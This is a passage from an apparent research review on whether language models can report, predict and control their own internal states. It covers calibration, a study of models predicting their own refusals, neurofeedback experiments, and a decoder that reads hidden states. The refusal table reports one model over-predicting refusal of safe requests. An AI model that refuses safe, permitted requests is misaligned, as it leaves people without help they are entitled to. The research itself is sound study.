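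The 32-billion-parameter model learned to make the intended choices before it could accurately report the preferences behind them. At an early checkpoint, the preferences revealed by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences but only 0.25 with the preferences it reported. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. Smaller Qwen models chose equally well but never learned to describe their choices accurately.

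The difference seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. The later checkpoint stored them five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough for existing mechanisms to put them into words. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained a smaller model with its later layers frozen, which forced it to store the preferences early. Its reports became much more accurate. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that a model can store facts in a form it can't use to answer later questions.

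The researchers also compared the components that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the average similarity was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same internal information as the choices, rather than being lucky guesses.

The model applied these preferences on behalf of fictional characters after narrow training, so they may not be a good guide to how it reports its own tendencies. The result still goes further than concept injection, because the model reported the content of something it had learned.

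### Confidence and predicted refusals

Users have a more practical reason to ask a model about itself when they want to know how far to trust an answer. A model is well calibrated if answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. One common measure of the error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

error = Σ (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

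where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total.

A model's confidence in an answer can be measured by the probability it assigns to that answer or by the confidence it states when asked. Tuning often makes the probability a less reliable measure, as *Spectrum Tuning* showed in its comparisons of Gemma and Qwen models.

The reweighting formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 60% and is right in 60% of such cases. If the reward favours that answer over the alternative by 2b, the answer's probability rises to about 92%. The model has learned nothing more about whether the answer is right, so it is now overconfident.

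A model's stated confidence can still be useful. Among the early studies that Lindsey reviews, one trained GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words, and another trained models to predict whether they knew an answer. But a model may not need to inspect what it has stored to do either. Lindsey points to a case in which the mechanism for recognising a familiar name seemed to work separately from the one that retrieved facts about it. A model could learn that it usually knows about famous people and be right most of the time.

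Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested stated confidence in a different kind of prediction. Four tuned models read 300 requests, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. They predicted whether they would refuse and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the same request in a new conversation. In the table, "mixed" requests are those that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. They are split into those it usually answered and those it usually refused.

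| Model | All requests | Mixed, usually answered | Mixed, usually refused | Highest confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 98.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 89.8% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 76.3% | 0.216 |

Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence was useful, since it gave its highest rating to 85% of its predictions and was nearly always right about them. Llama's stated confidence was not useful, though Llama was good at telling apart the requests it would refuse and the ones it would answer. Its sensitivity (d′) was 3.29, about the same as Sonnet 4.5's, but it predicted refusal far too often, including for many safe requests that it went on to answer.

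Most of these requests were easy to predict, because a model can judge them from what it has learned about what assistants usually refuse, without using any information about itself. The mixed requests are a harder test. A model would typically refuse one or two of the three wordings of such a request, so always predicting its more common response would be right about two-thirds of the time. The Claude models did somewhat better than this baseline, GPT-5.2 did about as well, and Llama did no better. Gondil also didn't test whether one model could predict another's refusals equally well.

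According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the overall evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal states is mixed. In one experiment it describes, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

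### Telling a model what to think about

Directing internal states is a different ability from reporting them. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the hidden states over the sentence aligned with the word's concept vector in each case.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. When told not to, most still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. In Opus 4.1, the extra activity disappeared by the final layer, so the word affected the internal states but not the text. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction, while sentences that only mentioned the word had weaker effects or none.

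This meets part of the standard for a usable handle, because a plain instruction selected what the model represented. But the model could do this without observing its own states. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may mark the word as worth attending to, through the same mechanism that lets a user choose a topic of conversation. The experiment also didn't test whether thinking about a word helps the user, or whether base models respond to the instruction in the same way.

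Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed the help that the instruction gives. Their four tuned models had to write the same sentence 50 times and maximise a score after each attempt, without knowing what it measured. The score came from a probe of their hidden states:

score = 100 · p, rounded down,

where p was, for example, the probe's probability that the sentence was positive. In another condition, the researchers subtracted this score from 100, so that the model would have to move its states the other way. In a third, the score was random.

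Because the sentence was fixed, a model could raise its score only by changing how it represented the same words. The final results differed in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but all the effects were small. In one set of tests, the probe's output rose under all three kinds of score, including the random one, so the change had little to do with the feedback.

Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models don't reliably control states that only they could have access to. Users don't need a model to meet this demanding standard, because someone who wants it to think about aquariums can tell it to. The result therefore counts against claims that models monitor and adjust their own states, but not against users directing those states with plain instructions.

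### Having a second model read the states

A user might also learn what is in a model's states by asking another model. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LATENTQA*, trained a decoder to answer plain-language questions about the hidden states of Llama 3 8B. The decoder began as a copy of the same tuned model. It received states from the original's middle layers in place of ordinary input, followed by a question.

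To make the training data, the researchers combined a hidden instruction with a harmless message. For example, they told the model to act like a pirate and then asked it the colour of the sky. Another AI model wrote questions and answers about how the model would behave. The decoder often saw only the states for the message, so it couldn't read the instruction directly, but those states still contained information about the instruction because the model had processed it first. The full set had 16,732 examples.

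The decoder could answer questions that its training hadn't covered. Given the states for a phrase about a subject such as a country or athlete, it answered factual questions about that subject with an average accuracy of 70% across six kinds of fact. Linear probes fitted to each kind averaged 38%, and an earlier method that used an untrained copy of the model averaged 32%.

This doesn't establish that the decoder read the facts from the states. If it read only that the subject was LeBron James, it could supply "basketball" from its own memory. Having the model play a hidden character is a better test, because the decoder has to identify the character. Using only the states for the user's message, the decoder identified scientists 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did using the whole conversation, including the model's replies. With a more varied set of characters, its advantage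 was only 2.7 points.

Pan and colleagues also used the decoder to change the original model. They described the result they wanted, such as "Be an unbiased person", and trained the model until the decoder gave the matching answer about the model's states. Before this training, the model gave a higher probability to the stereotyped version in 64.3% of sentence pairs. The training reduced that share to 60.9%. Telling the model to be unbiased instead raised it to 67.9%.

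A decoder can also make up answers, which Pan and colleagues list among its limitations. Its answers describe the original model but come from the decoder, so they don't show that instruction tuning has given the original model any access to its own states. Ordinary users can't use the method because it requires access to the hidden states and a separate round of training.

Later researchers have tried to teach models to do more of this themselves. Aoki and colleagues cite 2025 work by Li and colleagues on training models to explain their own computations, and a 2026 study by Goel and colleagues on training them to describe what they learned in fine-tuning. In both cases the model needs training beyond what makes it an assistant.
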